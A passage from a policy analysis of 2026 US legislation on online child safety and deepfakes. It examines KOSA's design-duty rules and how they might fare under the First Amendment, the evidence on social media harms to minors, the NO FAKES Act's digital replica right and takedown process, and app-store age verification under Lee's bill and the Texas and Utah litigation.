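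KOSA's limits on infinite scrolling and autoplay most resemble the feed rules that survived. Its duty to prevent eating disorders is less direct than the Texas requirement because it concerns features rather than posts, but a court could find that it has the same practical effect.

The law was still unsettled in August 2026, when the Congressional Research Service described the standards that could apply to the House's package. A design rule that restricts speech because of its content could face *strict scrutiny*, the hardest constitutional test to pass. A content-neutral rule could face *intermediate scrutiny*, which requires that it serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. Courts have also found that some limits on design do not restrict speech, and those limits need only a rational basis. If judges applied different tests to different parts of KOSA,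 they could strike down part of the duty of care and keep the rules on default settings, as the Senate's text expressly allows.

Platforms could also invoke Section 230, which shields them from suits over users' posts. In November 2023 a federal judge in California overseeing a large group of lawsuits against social media companies ruled that Section 230 barred claims about infinite scrolling, but she allowed claims about weak parental controls and appearance-altering filters to continue. KOSA would leave Section 230 unchanged, so a platform could raise the same defense against the FTC. The FTC would reply that Congress is unlikely to have named infinite scrolling in a new law if it meant Section 230 to prevent enforcement.

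### The verdicts of March 2026

Two juries reached verdicts against social media companies in the same week of March 2026.

In the Los Angeles trial, a 20-year-old woman said she had become addicted to Meta's platforms and Google's YouTube as a child and that they had damaged her mental health. The jury found that both companies had designed their products negligently and had failed to warn users of the danger. It awarded $3 million in compensation, with Meta responsible for 70%, and another $3 million in punitive damages. Snap and TikTok had settled before the trial.

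In Santa Fe, Meta was the only defendant. New Mexico's attorney general accused it of misleading the public about how safe its platforms were and of exposing children to sexual exploitation. The jury found that Meta had violated the state's consumer protection law and imposed $375 million in penalties.

The Los Angeles case is more relevant to KOSA because the judge told jurors not to hold the companies responsible for the content of users' posts, and they still found that the design had caused harm. This supports the claim that people can consider design and content separately. But the case involved one plaintiff suing under state negligence law, and a jury does not decide whether a statute violates the First Amendment. The Santa Fe verdict is less informative about design because much of that case concerned Meta's statements to the public.

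### Whether these features harm minors

The evidence is strongest on whether design keeps people online longer. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that switched randomly chosen adults from their usual ranked feeds to chronological ones for three months. The switch reduced time on Facebook by about a fifth and time on Instagram by about a tenth. Facebook users who kept the ranked feed spent 73% more time there than the average American user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more. KOSA would require platforms to offer minors a similar switch, but the experiment studied adults' politics, not teenagers' health.

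Experiments on mental health usually test a whole platform, and they tend to find small average effects. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues paid adults to leave one of the platforms for six weeks before the 2020 election. Leaving Facebook improved people's emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.04, compared with leaving for only a week. The Facebook effect would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Effects on a vulnerable minority could be much larger than these averages.

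*Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) compared American colleges that got Facebook at different times between 2004 and 2006. Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations. This is some of the best causal evidence that social media can do harm, but it is weak support for KOSA's theory of how. Facebook did not have infinite scrolling then, and for most of the period it had no news feed. The paper suggests that unfavorable comparisons with other students were the most likely explanation.

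The most relevant recent study of minors is observational. *Addictive Screen Use Trajectories and Suicidal Behaviors, Suicidal Ideation, and Mental Health in US Youths* (Xiao, Meng, Brown and colleagues, 2025) followed about 4,300 children from around age 10. Those whose social media use became increasingly addictive had roughly twice the risk of suicidal behavior. Total screen time at the start of the study did not predict that risk. These findings fit KOSA's emphasis on compulsive use rather than hours, but children already in distress may also turn to their phones compulsively, and the study could not show which came first in every case.

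A 2023 review by the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded that research did not support the claim that social media changes adolescents' health across the whole population, though it did not conclude that platforms are safe for every teenager.

There is good evidence that certain features increase use, and some evidence that compulsive use is associated with serious harm in minors. The evidence that a particular feature causes a particular disorder in minors is much weaker.

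Whether the research on social media is strong enough to defend KOSA depends on whether a court treats the law as regulating speech. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny and struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors, partly because the state relied on studies that showed correlations and small effects. The research on social media is better, but it would probably still fall short if a court applied strict scrutiny to KOSA's duty of care. It would easily be enough under a rational-basis test. The FTC's lawyers would therefore have a strong reason to base their first cases on infinite feeds and leave eating disorders for later.

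### The House version

In June 2026, the House passed its own version of KOSA as part of the KIDS Act. That version replaces the duty of care with a requirement that platforms maintain "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" to address a shorter list of harms. The comparison below relies on the Congressional Research Service and the Senate text.

| | Senate KOSA | House KOSA |
|---|---|---|
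| Main duty | Reasonable care in the design of features | Reasonable policies and procedures |
| Mental health harms | Eating disorders, suicidal behavior, depression, anxiety and compulsive use | None in the list of harms |
| Other harms | Violence, sexual exploitation, drugs and gambling, financial harm | Much the same |
| Services covered | Social media, games, messaging and video streaming | Platforms mainly for sharing users' content |
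| When a platform "knows" a user is a minor | Actual knowledge, or knowledge that the circumstances fairly imply | It knew or should have known |
| Controls on direct messages | No specific rules | Required for teenagers and parents |
| State attorneys general | May not enforce the duty of care | May enforce the whole section |
| Age verification | Not required | Not required |

Blackburn and Blumenthal both called the House version "toothless". That is fair for the eating disorder example, since the House bill would not make a platform do anything about a recommendation that worsened a girl's illness. It is less fair for the infinite feed, because the bill would still require platforms to limit features that encourage compulsive use by users they know are minors, and to let those users opt out of personalized recommendations. Brett Guthrie, who had negotiated the bill with Pallone, emphasized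 its "new rules for design features" when it passed, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *E&C Leaders Celebrate House Passage of KIDS Act* (2026).

Senators also objected that the House bill covered fewer services. Its KOSA section does, but the text in the Congressional Record (2026) has separate titles on social gaming platforms and AI chatbots. Cantwell's more serious warning was that the bill would stop cases like the one in Los Angeles, but as passed it expressly preserves state tort and product liability law.

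Supporters of the House bill objected to the duty of care because they feared it would lead to censorship and violate the First Amendment, CT Mirror reported. An industry source in Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) said companies were also more familiar with the House's "reasonable" standard. The House bill still raises some speech concerns because its main duty covers more than design features. A platform might, for example, need a policy on posts about using drugs or alcohol. Zach Lilly of NetChoice thought the bill was better than the Senate's but had the same constitutional weakness because it treated legal speech as inherently harmful.

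The House and Senate were closest to agreement on compulsive use, where the constitutional objection is also weakest. Congress could have limited the duty of care to compulsive use, and platforms could have met that duty without judging the content of any post. But it would not have covered eating disorders or suicide, and many of the parents who had campaigned for KOSA had lost children to suicide.

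## The NO FAKES Act and its place in the bargain

While KOSA is about minors, the NO FAKES Act would protect people of every age, living or dead, from realistic computer-generated imitations. It was also moving faster in the Senate. The Judiciary Committee approved it on 18 June 2026, nearly seven weeks before the Commerce Committee voted on KOSA.

Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, introduced the bill, S. 4591, on 20 May with Blackburn and 14 other senators. The 16 sponsors are split evenly between the parties. *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026), from the law firm Manatt, counts it as the fourth version since a discussion draft in 2023, and suggests that new supporters in media and technology may give the bill its best chance yet. The details below come from the committee's version, which the U.S. Senate published on 24 June.

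### A property right in a voice and a face

The bill defines a digital replica as a "newly created, computer-generated, highly realistic" representation that is readily identifiable as a particular person. It must show a performance the person never gave, or a real one whose fundamental character has been materially altered. The definition excludes a cartoon of a politician, which is not realistic enough, and a human impersonator, who is not computer-generated.

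The NO FAKES Act would give everyone, famous or not, the right to decide who may use a digital replica of their voice or likeness. The right would be property that a living person could license but not sell. A license could last up to ten years and would have to be in writing, with a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. A record company therefore could not have a new singer sign away her voice forever and for every purpose. Licenses for minors would need a court's approval, could last at most five years, and would end when the minor turned 18. These limits would not apply to licenses under a union contract that covers digital replicas.

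After a person's death, the right would pass to the heirs for ten years. They could then renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years after the death, if they showed that they had recently used the voice or likeness publicly. The committee made this much easier for performers' families by counting the sale of old recordings and films as public use, so a singer's estate would only need to keep an album on the market and file the paperwork.

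The committee also gave the heirs of people who died at least ten years before enactment a short period to register. Elvis Presley died in 1977, so his estate could claim the right and keep renewing it until 2047.

### Liability, takedowns and exclusions

The bill would make people and companies liable for making an unauthorized replica available to the public, or for distributing a product that is designed mainly to copy identified people without permission or is marketed for that purpose. The maker of a general voice generator would not be liable just because a customer misused it.

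A person who posts a replica would be liable only if they knew it was unauthorized or deliberately avoided finding out. A platform that hosts users' posts would normally be liable only after receiving a notice or a court order. Section 230 would not protect it, because the bill classifies itself as an intellectual property law, a category that Section 230 does not cover. Instead, the platform could avoid liability by following a procedure much like the one for online copyright complaints:

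1. The person depicted, or someone with authority to act for them, sends a signed notice that identifies the replica. The notice states a good-faith belief that the replica is unauthorized and that no exclusion applies.
2. The platform removes the post as soon as feasible and tells both sides. A site built around users' uploads must also remove later uploads that match the post's *digital fingerprint*, a code that identifies copies of the same material.
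3. The uploader may send a counter-notice, explaining under penalty of perjury why the removal was a mistake.
4. The platform may then restore the post after at least 14 days, unless the person who complained sues.

A plaintiff who won in court would receive either a fixed amount or their actual losses plus the defendant's profits, whichever was greater.

| Who made the replica available | Fixed amount |
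|---|---|
| An individual | $5,000 per work |
| A company that is not an online service | $25,000 per work |
| An online service that made a good-faith effort to follow the procedure | $25,000 per work |
| An online service that did not | $5,000 per display, copy or transmission, up to $750,000 per work |

The exclusions cover replicas in genuine news, public affairs and sports reporting. They also cover documentaries and biographical works, even partly fictionalized ones, unless the replica gives the false impression that the person took part. Other exclusions cover fleeting or negligible uses and uses "consistent with the public interest in bona fide commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire, or parody". None of these exclusions applies if the replica depicts sexually explicit conduct.

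### A song, a satire and a phone call

Suppose a fan uses an AI music tool to make a new song in a living star's voice and uploads it to a video site. The bill is well suited to this case because listeners recognize the voice, the star never sang the song, and no exclusion fits a song that only borrows the voice for its appeal. The fan would owe at least $5,000 and could not use an "AI-generated" label as a defense, because the bill rules out such disclaimers.

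The star could have the song taken down, and so could a record company with an exclusive contract with her. The site would also have to remove later uploads of the same song. But a fingerprint identifies specific material rather than a voice, so a different song in her voice would require another notice. The company behind the music tool would be liable only if it had built or marketed the tool to copy particular singers without permission.

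If a comedian posts a realistic AI video of the president appointing a dog to the Supreme Court, the video is a digital replica, but the exclusion for satire should protect it. The comedian would not have to prove that viewers knew it was fake, because the limit on false impressions applies to documentaries and biographical works, not to satire.

A realistic video of the president announcing a missile strike, with no obvious joke, would be harder to defend. The president's lawyers would argue that it was not "bona fide" satire, and the bill does not define the term.

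The third case is a scam call in which a criminal clones a young man's voice from a video, phones his grandmother and asks for bail money. The bill's sponsors have emphasized this kind of harm. In announcing the House version, Representative María Elvira Salazar's office (2026) said the bill would protect Americans from fraud, and Blackburn said that AI should not give scammers "a free pass". But the bill makes people liable for the "public display, distribution, transmission, or communication" of a replica, or for "otherwise making available to the public", so a private call to one person probably does not qualify. A plaintiff could argue that "public" modifies only "display" and that any transmission counts, but "otherwise" suggests that everything on the list is a way of reaching the public.

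Even if a court accepted the plaintiff's argument, the right to sue would belong to the grandson, whose voice the criminal copied, not to the grandmother who lost the money. He would also have to find the caller, who had already broken fraud laws. The bill would be more useful against public scams, such as an online ad in which a cloned celebrity recommends a fake investment. The celebrity could have the ad removed without first identifying who made it.

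### Why the bill was part of the trade

White House officials and House leaders reportedly considered adding the NO FAKES Act to their preemption plans to win Blackburn's support. The bill would have been a natural choice because she has ties to the music industry and has defended Tennessee's own law on cloned voices. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reports that at the committee's June meeting she called the bill "a critical component" of a single national rulebook for AI. With the bill in the package, she could present preemption as part of a law that also protected Tennessee musicians.

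The bill also had influential supporters. The RIAA, the record companies' trade association, welcomed the committee's vote (*Unanimous Senate Action Advances NO FAKES Act*, 2026). SAG-AFTRA, the union for actors and broadcasters, collected more than 16,000 signatures on an open letter of support. In April, Senator Marsha Blackburn's office publicized a roundtable with more than 20 artists who backed the bill. S&P Global (2026) described a coalition ranging from Hollywood and the recording industry to major technology companies. YouTube and TikTok supported the bill, although they would have to carry out many of the takedowns.

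RIAA also listed the White House's March framework among the bill's supporters, though the framework had not endorsed this particular bill.

Of the three measures that Blackburn's office listed, the NO FAKES Act had the least to do with child safety. KOSA would regulate services that minors use, and age verification exists to tell minors from adults. The NO FAKES Act would give adults and minors the same basic right. Its main provisions on minors let parents sue on their behalf and limit how minors can license their likenesses, which matters chiefly to child performers.

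The NO FAKES Act does have some connection to online safety, however. At a May 2025 Senate hearing on an earlier version, senators warned that AI replicas threatened children as well as artists' livelihoods, Tech Policy Press reported. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation and the Rape, Abuse & Incest National Network, which both attended the White House meeting of 8 June, supported the bill, according to Senator Marsha Blackburn's office. But Congress had already passed a law on sexual deepfakes, the Take It Down Act, so for children the NO FAKES Act would mainly add protection against other kinds of impersonation. If classmates posted a fake video of a 14-year-old making racist remarks, for example, her parents could demand its removal and sue.

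The trade offered many supporters of the NO FAKES Act little that the bill could not achieve alone. Half of its 16 Senate sponsors were Democrats, who could vote for the bill on its own without accepting preemption of state AI laws. Adding the bill to the trade might have secured Blackburn's vote, but it would not have secured the votes of all the sponsors, since at least one of the Democrats, Richard Blumenthal, rejected the trade.

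### The committee vote of 18 June

The Judiciary Committee approved the bill by voice vote. *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, called the vote unanimous, but Roll Call reported that Republicans Ted Cruz, Mike Lee and Eric Schmitt and Democrat Alex Padilla had reservations. Lee said the draft raised "potentially significant concerns regarding free speech" and hoped to work with its supporters on them. Padilla thought the new version was much better than earlier ones, but wanted its duties to be better suited to music streaming services, video game developers and platforms of different sizes.

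The committee replaced the May text with a revision prepared by Coons and Blackburn, the U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026). The new text made renewal easier for heirs and included two changes that would reduce liability.

The first protects people who create a lookalike by accident. A studio might generate a fictional dentist for a commercial and then hear from a real dentist with the same face. The studio would not be liable if the resemblance was purely coincidental and the real dentist was not publicly known or his likeness had no commercial value. A disclaimer denying any resemblance would not count as evidence of coincidence.

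In the second change, the committee narrowed the bill's definition of user uploads to exclude characters and other material that players generate or customize inside a video game. Sites built around uploads have a duty to look for matching copies, and a game that let players design their own avatars would now be less likely to count as one. This met part of Padilla's concern. Neither change dealt with satire, and the exclusion for it remained almost the same as in May.

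### Cruz's objection of 30 September

On 30 September, Blackburn asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a request that any one senator can block. Cruz objected on the floor. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), which relays a Politico report, gives the fullest account of the exchange.

Cruz argued that the bill was not ready because it might restrict free speech. He asked whether it could apply to AI-generated images and videos like those Trump often shares on social media, or to satire from publications such as The Onion. He told Blackburn he was "happy to work with" her but objected "at least as of now."

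Blackburn denied that the bill threatened free speech. She said it would set "clear guardrails" to protect creators, and described it as a tool against online scams that would plainly be illegal offline. In reply, Coons called it "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is" and said it had already been through hearings, technical review and committee votes with support from both parties.

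Neither reply, as Raw Story reports them, addressed Cruz's examples. Coons defended the process, but a bill can go through every stage and still have a flaw. Blackburn talked about scams when Cruz had asked about satire. They could have answered better by pointing out that the bill excludes satire from liability. The Onion's written jokes would not need the exclusion, because a written joke is not a replica of anyone's voice or likeness.

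Trump's videos are a less clear case. If he posted a realistic video of a rival confessing to a crime, he could call it satire or commentary, but the rival would call it a fabrication, and a court would have to decide.

Raw Story presents the objection as part of a feud between Cruz and Blackburn that began when their 2025 compromise on the moratorium collapsed. The feud may have made Cruz less willing to help her, but he had already raised the free speech concern in committee in June, as had senators who had no quarrel with Blackburn. Raw Story also says that he voted for the bill in committee, but that was a voice vote, which does not record individual votes.

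He did not oppose all takedown rules. During the exchange, he pointed to the Take It Down Act, which he wrote, as the only major AI bill to have become law in that Congress. It too requires platforms to remove material after a complaint. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz’s Bipartisan Effort to Protect Teenagers from Deepfake ‘Revenge Porn’*, Senator Cory Booker had blocked an earlier version with the same kind of objection. But that act covers sexual images published without consent, and moderators can usually recognize those more easily than they can tell satire from deception.

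Another of Cruz's remarks, as PolitiQuote presents it, makes him sound more hostile to the NO FAKES Act than he was. *I don't see a path that [No Fakes] actually gets to pass* quotes him recounting what he had told Trump about a bill's chances in the Senate. The website added the bracketed name, which is almost certainly wrong because Cruz went on to say that he knew of no Democrat who supported the bill, and eight Democrats had sponsored the NO FAKES Act. He was probably talking about the wider package, which Raw Story says he had told Trump could not realistically pass.

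The bill could still pass after the objection, but Senate leaders would have to find time for a debate and, if an opponent insisted, 60 votes to end it.

### Whether the exclusions would prevent over-removal

The exclusions are a good answer to the claim that the bill would outlaw satire. But critics also predict that platforms would remove satire that the bill allows. Amy Bos of NetChoice said in June that the bill would give platforms "a dangerous financial incentive" to take down too much, Roll Call reported. A platform would have to decide whether to remove a comedian's video long before a court could rule that an exclusion protects it.

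Suppose a platform receives a notice about the golden retriever video, and its lawyers are 95% sure that the video counts as satire. If the platform removes the video, it owes nothing. If it leaves the video up, it has a 5% chance of owing at least $25,000, an expected cost of at least $1,250. If a court also found that the platform had not made a good-faith effort to follow the procedure, it could owe up to $750,000. That would raise the expected cost to as much as $37,500, far more than all but a few videos earn a platform.

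Going to court would be expensive for a platform even if it won, because it would recover reasonable legal fees only if the plaintiff had sued in bad faith. A successful plaintiff would recover them automatically.

The bill limits what platforms owe for honest mistakes about whether a video is a digital replica. A platform that reasonably believed a video was not a replica, perhaps because it looked like real footage, would owe only the plaintiff's actual losses. This limit would not apply if the platform knew the video was a replica but reasonably believed it was satire.

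Uploaders would also face stricter requirements than complainants. A complaint needs only an electronic signature, while a counter-notice needs an address and a physical signature that a notary has witnessed in person. The platform must send the complainant a copy of the counter-notice before it restores the post, so an anonymous satirist who wanted a post restored would have to reveal their identity to the politician they had mocked. The politician might be able to learn it even without a counter-notice, because a court clerk would have to issue a subpoena for the uploader's identity if the paperwork was in order.

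Even after a valid counter-notice, the platform could choose not to restore the video. If it did, the video would already have been offline for at least two weeks, a long delay for topical humor.

Supporters can point to the penalty for false complaints as a deterrent. Anyone who knowingly misrepresents that a post is unauthorized or that no exclusion applies would owe at least $25,000, and failing to consider the exclusions in good faith would count as a knowing misrepresentation. This should discourage studios and politicians' lawyers from sending bulk notices without looking at the posts. It would be less likely to deter a politician who had considered the exclusions and sincerely believed that a cruel video was not satire.

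RIAA's *Senate & House Reintroduce Bill to Combat AI Deepfakes* (2026) presents the takedown procedure as an advantage for platforms, since they can avoid liability by removing material promptly. That is true, and it may help explain why YouTube and TikTok supported the bill. But critics object to this same incentive to remove material. A platform can be content with a law that always makes deleting a post the safe choice, so its support is weak evidence that the bill would protect its users' speech.

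The sponsors could have fixed much of this without weakening singers' protection against cloned voices. They could have dropped the notary requirement and required platforms to restore a post after a valid counter-notice unless the complainant sued. They could also have extended the protection for honest mistakes to platforms that reasonably believe an exclusion applies. A platform would still have had to remove the fan's song but would have had much less reason to remove the comedian's video.

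## What the age verification mandate would have required

Blackburn's office did not name the bill behind its "age verification requirements", but Politico's and Mitchell's sources identified it as Senator Mike Lee's App Store Accountability Act. KOSA would not require age checks. The details below come from the U.S. Congress' *App Store Accountability Act* (2025), as Lee introduced it in May 2025. The negotiators could have changed that text.

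Lee's bill would require app stores with more than five million users in the United States, in practice mainly Apple's and Google's, to verify their users' ages. The stores would have to establish each user's age category but not their name. App developers would have to use the store's result but would not have to run their own checks. The bill would cover only apps for phones and tablets, not websites opened in a browser or programs for laptops and game consoles.

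Even so, nearly everyone who set up a new smartphone would have to go through a check.

### Two people download a chess app

Suppose a 35-year-old woman buys her first iPhone and wants to play chess on it.

1. When she opens an account, Apple asks for her age and verifies it by a "commercially available method or process" that is reasonably designed to be accurate. Apple chooses the method.
2. Apple puts her in one of four categories: young child (under 13), child (13 to 15), teenager (16 or 17) or adult.
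3. When she downloads the chess app, its developer requests her category and Apple sends "adult". Apple does not have to send her name, her birth date or anything she used to prove her age.
4. She needs nobody's consent, so the download goes ahead.

A user would not have to prove her age again for the next app. A developer could ask Apple to confirm her age category once a year, or sooner if the developer reasonably suspected that someone else was using her account.

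A 15-year-old boy would wait longer for the chess app because he would need a parent's consent to download it. Apple would class him as a child and link his account to a parent's after verifying that the parent was an adult. The parent would then see what data the app collects and shares, how the developer protects that data, and the app's age rating if it has one. If the parent agreed, Apple would tell the developer that the user was between 13 and 15 and had a parent's consent.

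The parent would have to agree again before the boy bought anything inside the app and after any "significant change", such as new advertisements or a new kind of data collection. The parent could also withdraw consent, and Apple would then have to tell the developer.

Lee's bill applies these requirements to every app, so the boy would need permission even for one that contacts emergency services. The Texas law at the center of much of the litigation, by contrast, lets minors download certain emergency-service and college admissions test apps without a parent's consent.

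The text also leaves unclear whether Apple would have to check the ages of existing customers. Apple would have to verify a person's age when they create an account, but most American adults with an iPhone already have one. Since Apple would also have to give developers the age category of "any user", it might have to check these customers too. Utah legislators extended their own law in 2026 to cover accounts created earlier and apps that come installed on the phone, according to KSL's *Why America's biggest companies gave up the fight*. Lee's bill is triggered by downloads, so it would not cover a browser that came with the phone. The boy could use that browser to visit the websites of many of the same services without an age check.

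The bill also doesn't explain how a store should identify a parent. It defines a parent as an adult with the legal right to make decisions for the child, but it expressly tells the store to verify only that the account holder is an adult. A child's 19-year-old brother could pass. Apple could ask for a birth certificate or custody papers, but it would then be collecting information much more sensitive than a person's age.

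The act would take effect a year after enactment. The Federal Trade Commission would have the same year to publish its guidance, so companies might not receive it until the day they had to start complying.

### Ways to check an age

An app store could ask for an identity document or a payment card, or use software that estimates age from a photograph of the user's face. It could also accept a cryptographic proof that the user is an adult, which doesn't reveal her name or birth date. To set this up, an issuer such as a state licensing agency checks her birth date once and puts a signed credential on her phone. The phone uses that credential to send the proof when the store requests it.

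| Method | Accuracy | Data the store receives | Who has trouble using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity document | High, if the document is genuine and belongs to the user | Name, birth date, document number and usually a photograph | People without a current document, including many younger teenagers |
| Payment card | Low, since a child can borrow a parent's card | Card number and name, which the store may already have | Adults without a credit card |
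| Facial estimation | Good for people well above the age limit, poor for people near it | A photograph, which the store can delete after the estimate | Young adults, and anyone the software misjudges |
| Proof that reveals only age | As good as the document behind it | The answer to one question | People without the document or a suitable phone |

The last method is clearly the best for privacy, but it does not help anyone who lacks a document. Lee's bill would give developers a similar benefit whichever method the store chose, because they would receive only the category, though the store might still see everything.

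The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, independently tests facial age estimation software. In its Challenge 25 scenario, a person passes as an adult only if the software estimates their age as at least 25, the same threshold shops use when deciding whom to ask for identification. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported that the best false positive rate, meaning the share of underage people accepted as 25 or older, was 0.017 in NIST's May 2026 results, plus or minus 0.010. At that rate, about 17,000 of every million minors who tried to pass would succeed, with a range of 7,000 to 27,000.

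Age estimation software has improved quickly. In NIST's first results, published in May 2024, products wrongly passed between 4.7% and 35.3% of minors, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST*.

NIST separately measures false negatives, which are adults whom the software takes for minors, so 17,000 in a million is not an estimate of how many adults would be misjudged. The false negative rate depends on the person's age and on where the store sets the threshold. Each percentage point in that rate would wrongly stop 10,000 adults in a million.

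With a threshold of 25, many more adults than that would fail even if the software never made a mistake. A 20-year-old whose age was correctly estimated as 20 would not pass. People aged 18 to 24 make up a little over a tenth of American adults, so more than 100,000 adults in every million would need a second check, probably with a document. A store that lowered the threshold to 18 would stop fewer adults but let through more 17-year-olds. The 35-year-old chess player would usually pass at either threshold.

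Facial estimation is also poorly suited to the bill's categories for minors, since a face looks much the same just before and just after a sixteenth birthday. Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive at the time, preferred to have parents supply a child's age when they set up the child's account, according to Sellers (2026), in *A court is weighing whether Texas can require age checks*. The White House had suggested a similar approach in March. This would be cheap and require very little new data, but it would fail whenever a child opened an account alone and claimed to be 35. To catch that child, a store would also have to check the ages of actual adults, so a law about minors affects every adult.

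### The pornography bills

The SCREEN Act, which advocates wanted added to the package, concerns age checks on pornography sites, not app stores. Many conservatives preferred the SAFE for Kids Act, a bill by Senator Jim Banks of Indiana with the same purpose. Banks's bill shares its short name with New York's law on social media feeds but is otherwise unrelated to it.

Mitchell reported that child safety groups considered Banks's bill stronger because the House had weakened its version of the SCREEN Act. The House added preemption language and required age checks only on sites where at least 30% of the content was pornographic. If a court counted by number of videos, a site with 10,000 videos could carry 2,900 pornographic ones without having to check users' ages.

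The pornography bills would require an adult to prove her age to see sexual material on a phone or a laptop, but not to read the news or play chess. Lee's bill would require her to prove her age once to the app store, whatever she wanted to download, but she could still visit a pornography site in her browser without proving it again. The pornography bills had much firmer legal support.

### What the Supreme Court allowed in 2025

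On 27 June 2025, the Supreme Court voted 6 to 3 in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* to uphold a Texas law that requires commercial websites to check users' ages if more than a third of their content is sexual material harmful to minors.

The Court had been less receptive to such laws before. In *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2004), it applied strict scrutiny to a federal law that punished websites for making such material available to minors but gave them a defense if they checked ages, for example by requiring a credit card. It left the law blocked because filtering software on home computers might protect children just as well while burdening adults less.

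The 2025 majority applied intermediate scrutiny instead. It reasoned that a state may keep minors from seeing material that is obscene for them, since they have no constitutional right to see it, and that this power includes ordinary means of enforcement, such as asking for proof of age. Adults have a right to the material, but in the majority's view they have no right to avoid proving their age first, so the burden on them was only incidental. The three dissenters would have kept strict scrutiny because the law burdened adults' access to protected speech on the basis of its content.

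This reasoning would support the SCREEN Act almost directly, but it would support Lee's bill much less. A 15-year-old has a constitutional right to use most of what an app store offers, including newspapers, Bibles and chess games. The Texas pornography law also did not require parental permission. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, a 2011 case about violent video games, the Court doubted that a state could stop others from conveying protected speech to minors merely because their parents might disapprove.

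### The Texas and Utah app store laws

Texas's own App Store Accountability Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2026, gave courts a chance to decide how far the 2025 ruling extends. The Computer & Communications Industry Association and a group of students sued, and on 23 December 2025 Judge Robert Pitman in Austin blocked the law. He applied strict scrutiny and compared an app store to a bookstore.

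His order blocked the law for about five months. CCIA's *Litigation to Protect Free Speech and Interstate Commerce*, a timeline from one of the plaintiffs, shows that the federal Fifth Circuit appeals court temporarily suspended the order in May. The Texas Tribune noted that the judges gave no reasons. Tech Times' *Apple App Store Use in Texas Begins Mandatory Age Verification* (2026) reported on 3 June that Apple was starting to check ages in the state.

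The judges gave their reasons a day later, in the Fifth Circuit's *Students Engaged in Advancing Texas v. Paxton* (2026). They thought Pitman had probably been wrong to apply strict scrutiny because an app listing proposes a commercial transaction, and governments have more freedom to regulate commercial speech. They reasoned that even a free app involves such a transaction, since users provide their data in exchange. A minor who downloads one agrees to a contract on how the company may use that data and may give up the right to sue in court. Texas therefore needed only a "reasonable fit" between its rules and its aim of helping parents supervise their children. The judges added in a footnote that the law might not regulate speech at all.

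They also objected to the breadth of Pitman's order. They argued that any relief should protect only the student plaintiffs and identified members of the trade association. On that view, Texas could still enforce the law against other companies even if the challengers won.

On 6 July the Supreme Court refused to block the law again. The docket, the U.S. Supreme Court's *No. 25A1389* (2026), records the denial without explanation, and Wyoming Public Media's *Supreme Court lets Texas restrict minors' access to app stores* (2026) describes the order as unsigned. The Fifth Circuit heard the appeal on 4 August. Sellers reports that the Texas solicitor general, William Peterson, compared app stores to shopping malls and said the law was about contracts, not content. Texas could keep enforcing the law while the judges considered the case.

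These rulings made Lee's bill look safer than it had in December, but they resolve little. The June order was a prediction about who would win the appeal, and only two of the three judges joined its reasoning. Judge Haynes agreed only with the result. The Supreme Court's silence could mean that the justices approved of the reasoning or merely that they saw no emergency. A Fifth Circuit decision would bind federal courts only in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, and opponents of a federal act could sue elsewhere.

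The commercial speech argument is also open to attack. CCIA (2026) argued in its request to the Supreme Court that the Texas law burdens access to "an unprecedented amount of protected speech". ITIF, in its *Amicus Brief to the Supreme Court of the United States* (2026), complained that Texas had tried to "age-gate internet use". That is too strong, because people in Texas can still open websites in a browser without an app store. ITIF's complaint that the judges had treated much of the internet as commercial speech is better founded. A newspaper subscription is a commercial transaction too, but a state could not easily justify making every adult prove her age before buying one. The legal scholar Goldman criticized the court in *Fifth Circuit Keeps Doing Fifth Circuit Things* for first lifting the block without an opinion, though he opposes every law that requires age checks online.

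The breadth of these laws both helps and hurts them in court. Because Texas treats a Bible app and a gambling app alike, it can argue that its law doesn't depend on content and so shouldn't face strict scrutiny. But even under intermediate scrutiny, requiring consent for a Bible app may burden too much speech. The narrower consent rule in the study from the Virginia Division of Legislative Services would burden much less speech, but it depends partly on an app's age rating, and therefore on the app's content.

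Lee's bill would make teenagers ask permission for more apps than the Texas law does, because it lacks that law's exceptions for emergency and testing apps. Pitman had treated those exceptions as signs that Texas was favoring some content, so Congress would avoid that criticism by omitting them.

McDermott's *Effort to invalidate original Utah App Store Act voluntarily dismissed* explains that the trade association challenging Utah's law agreed on 21 April 2026 to drop its suit after the legislature delayed the law's main duties until 6 May 2027. The association did not concede that the law is constitutional. Families, not state officials, will enforce the law through private lawsuits, so companies may have to wait for a family to sue before they can challenge it again. Louisiana has also delayed its similar law until 2027, which leaves Texas as the main test.

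### Anonymity and stolen data

Lee's bill requires proof of age, and a store could accept a facial estimate or an age-only proof that did not identify the user. Adults could also reach much of the same content in a browser. Loesel's argument that the bill would force "every adult to prove their identity to reach lawful content" is partly right, because people who failed the facial estimate would probably have to show a document, and the bill does not require stores to offer a method that protects anonymity.

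How much anonymity an adult would lose depends on whom she wants to be anonymous to. Other users of a discussion app would learn nothing new about her, and its developer would learn only that she was over 18. The app store would learn the most, but it already has many customers' names and payment details, along with a record of their downloads. Someone who had opened an account under a false name and used only free apps would lose more than those customers. If the store kept her identity document, investigators could demand it and use it to connect her real name to every app she had downloaded.

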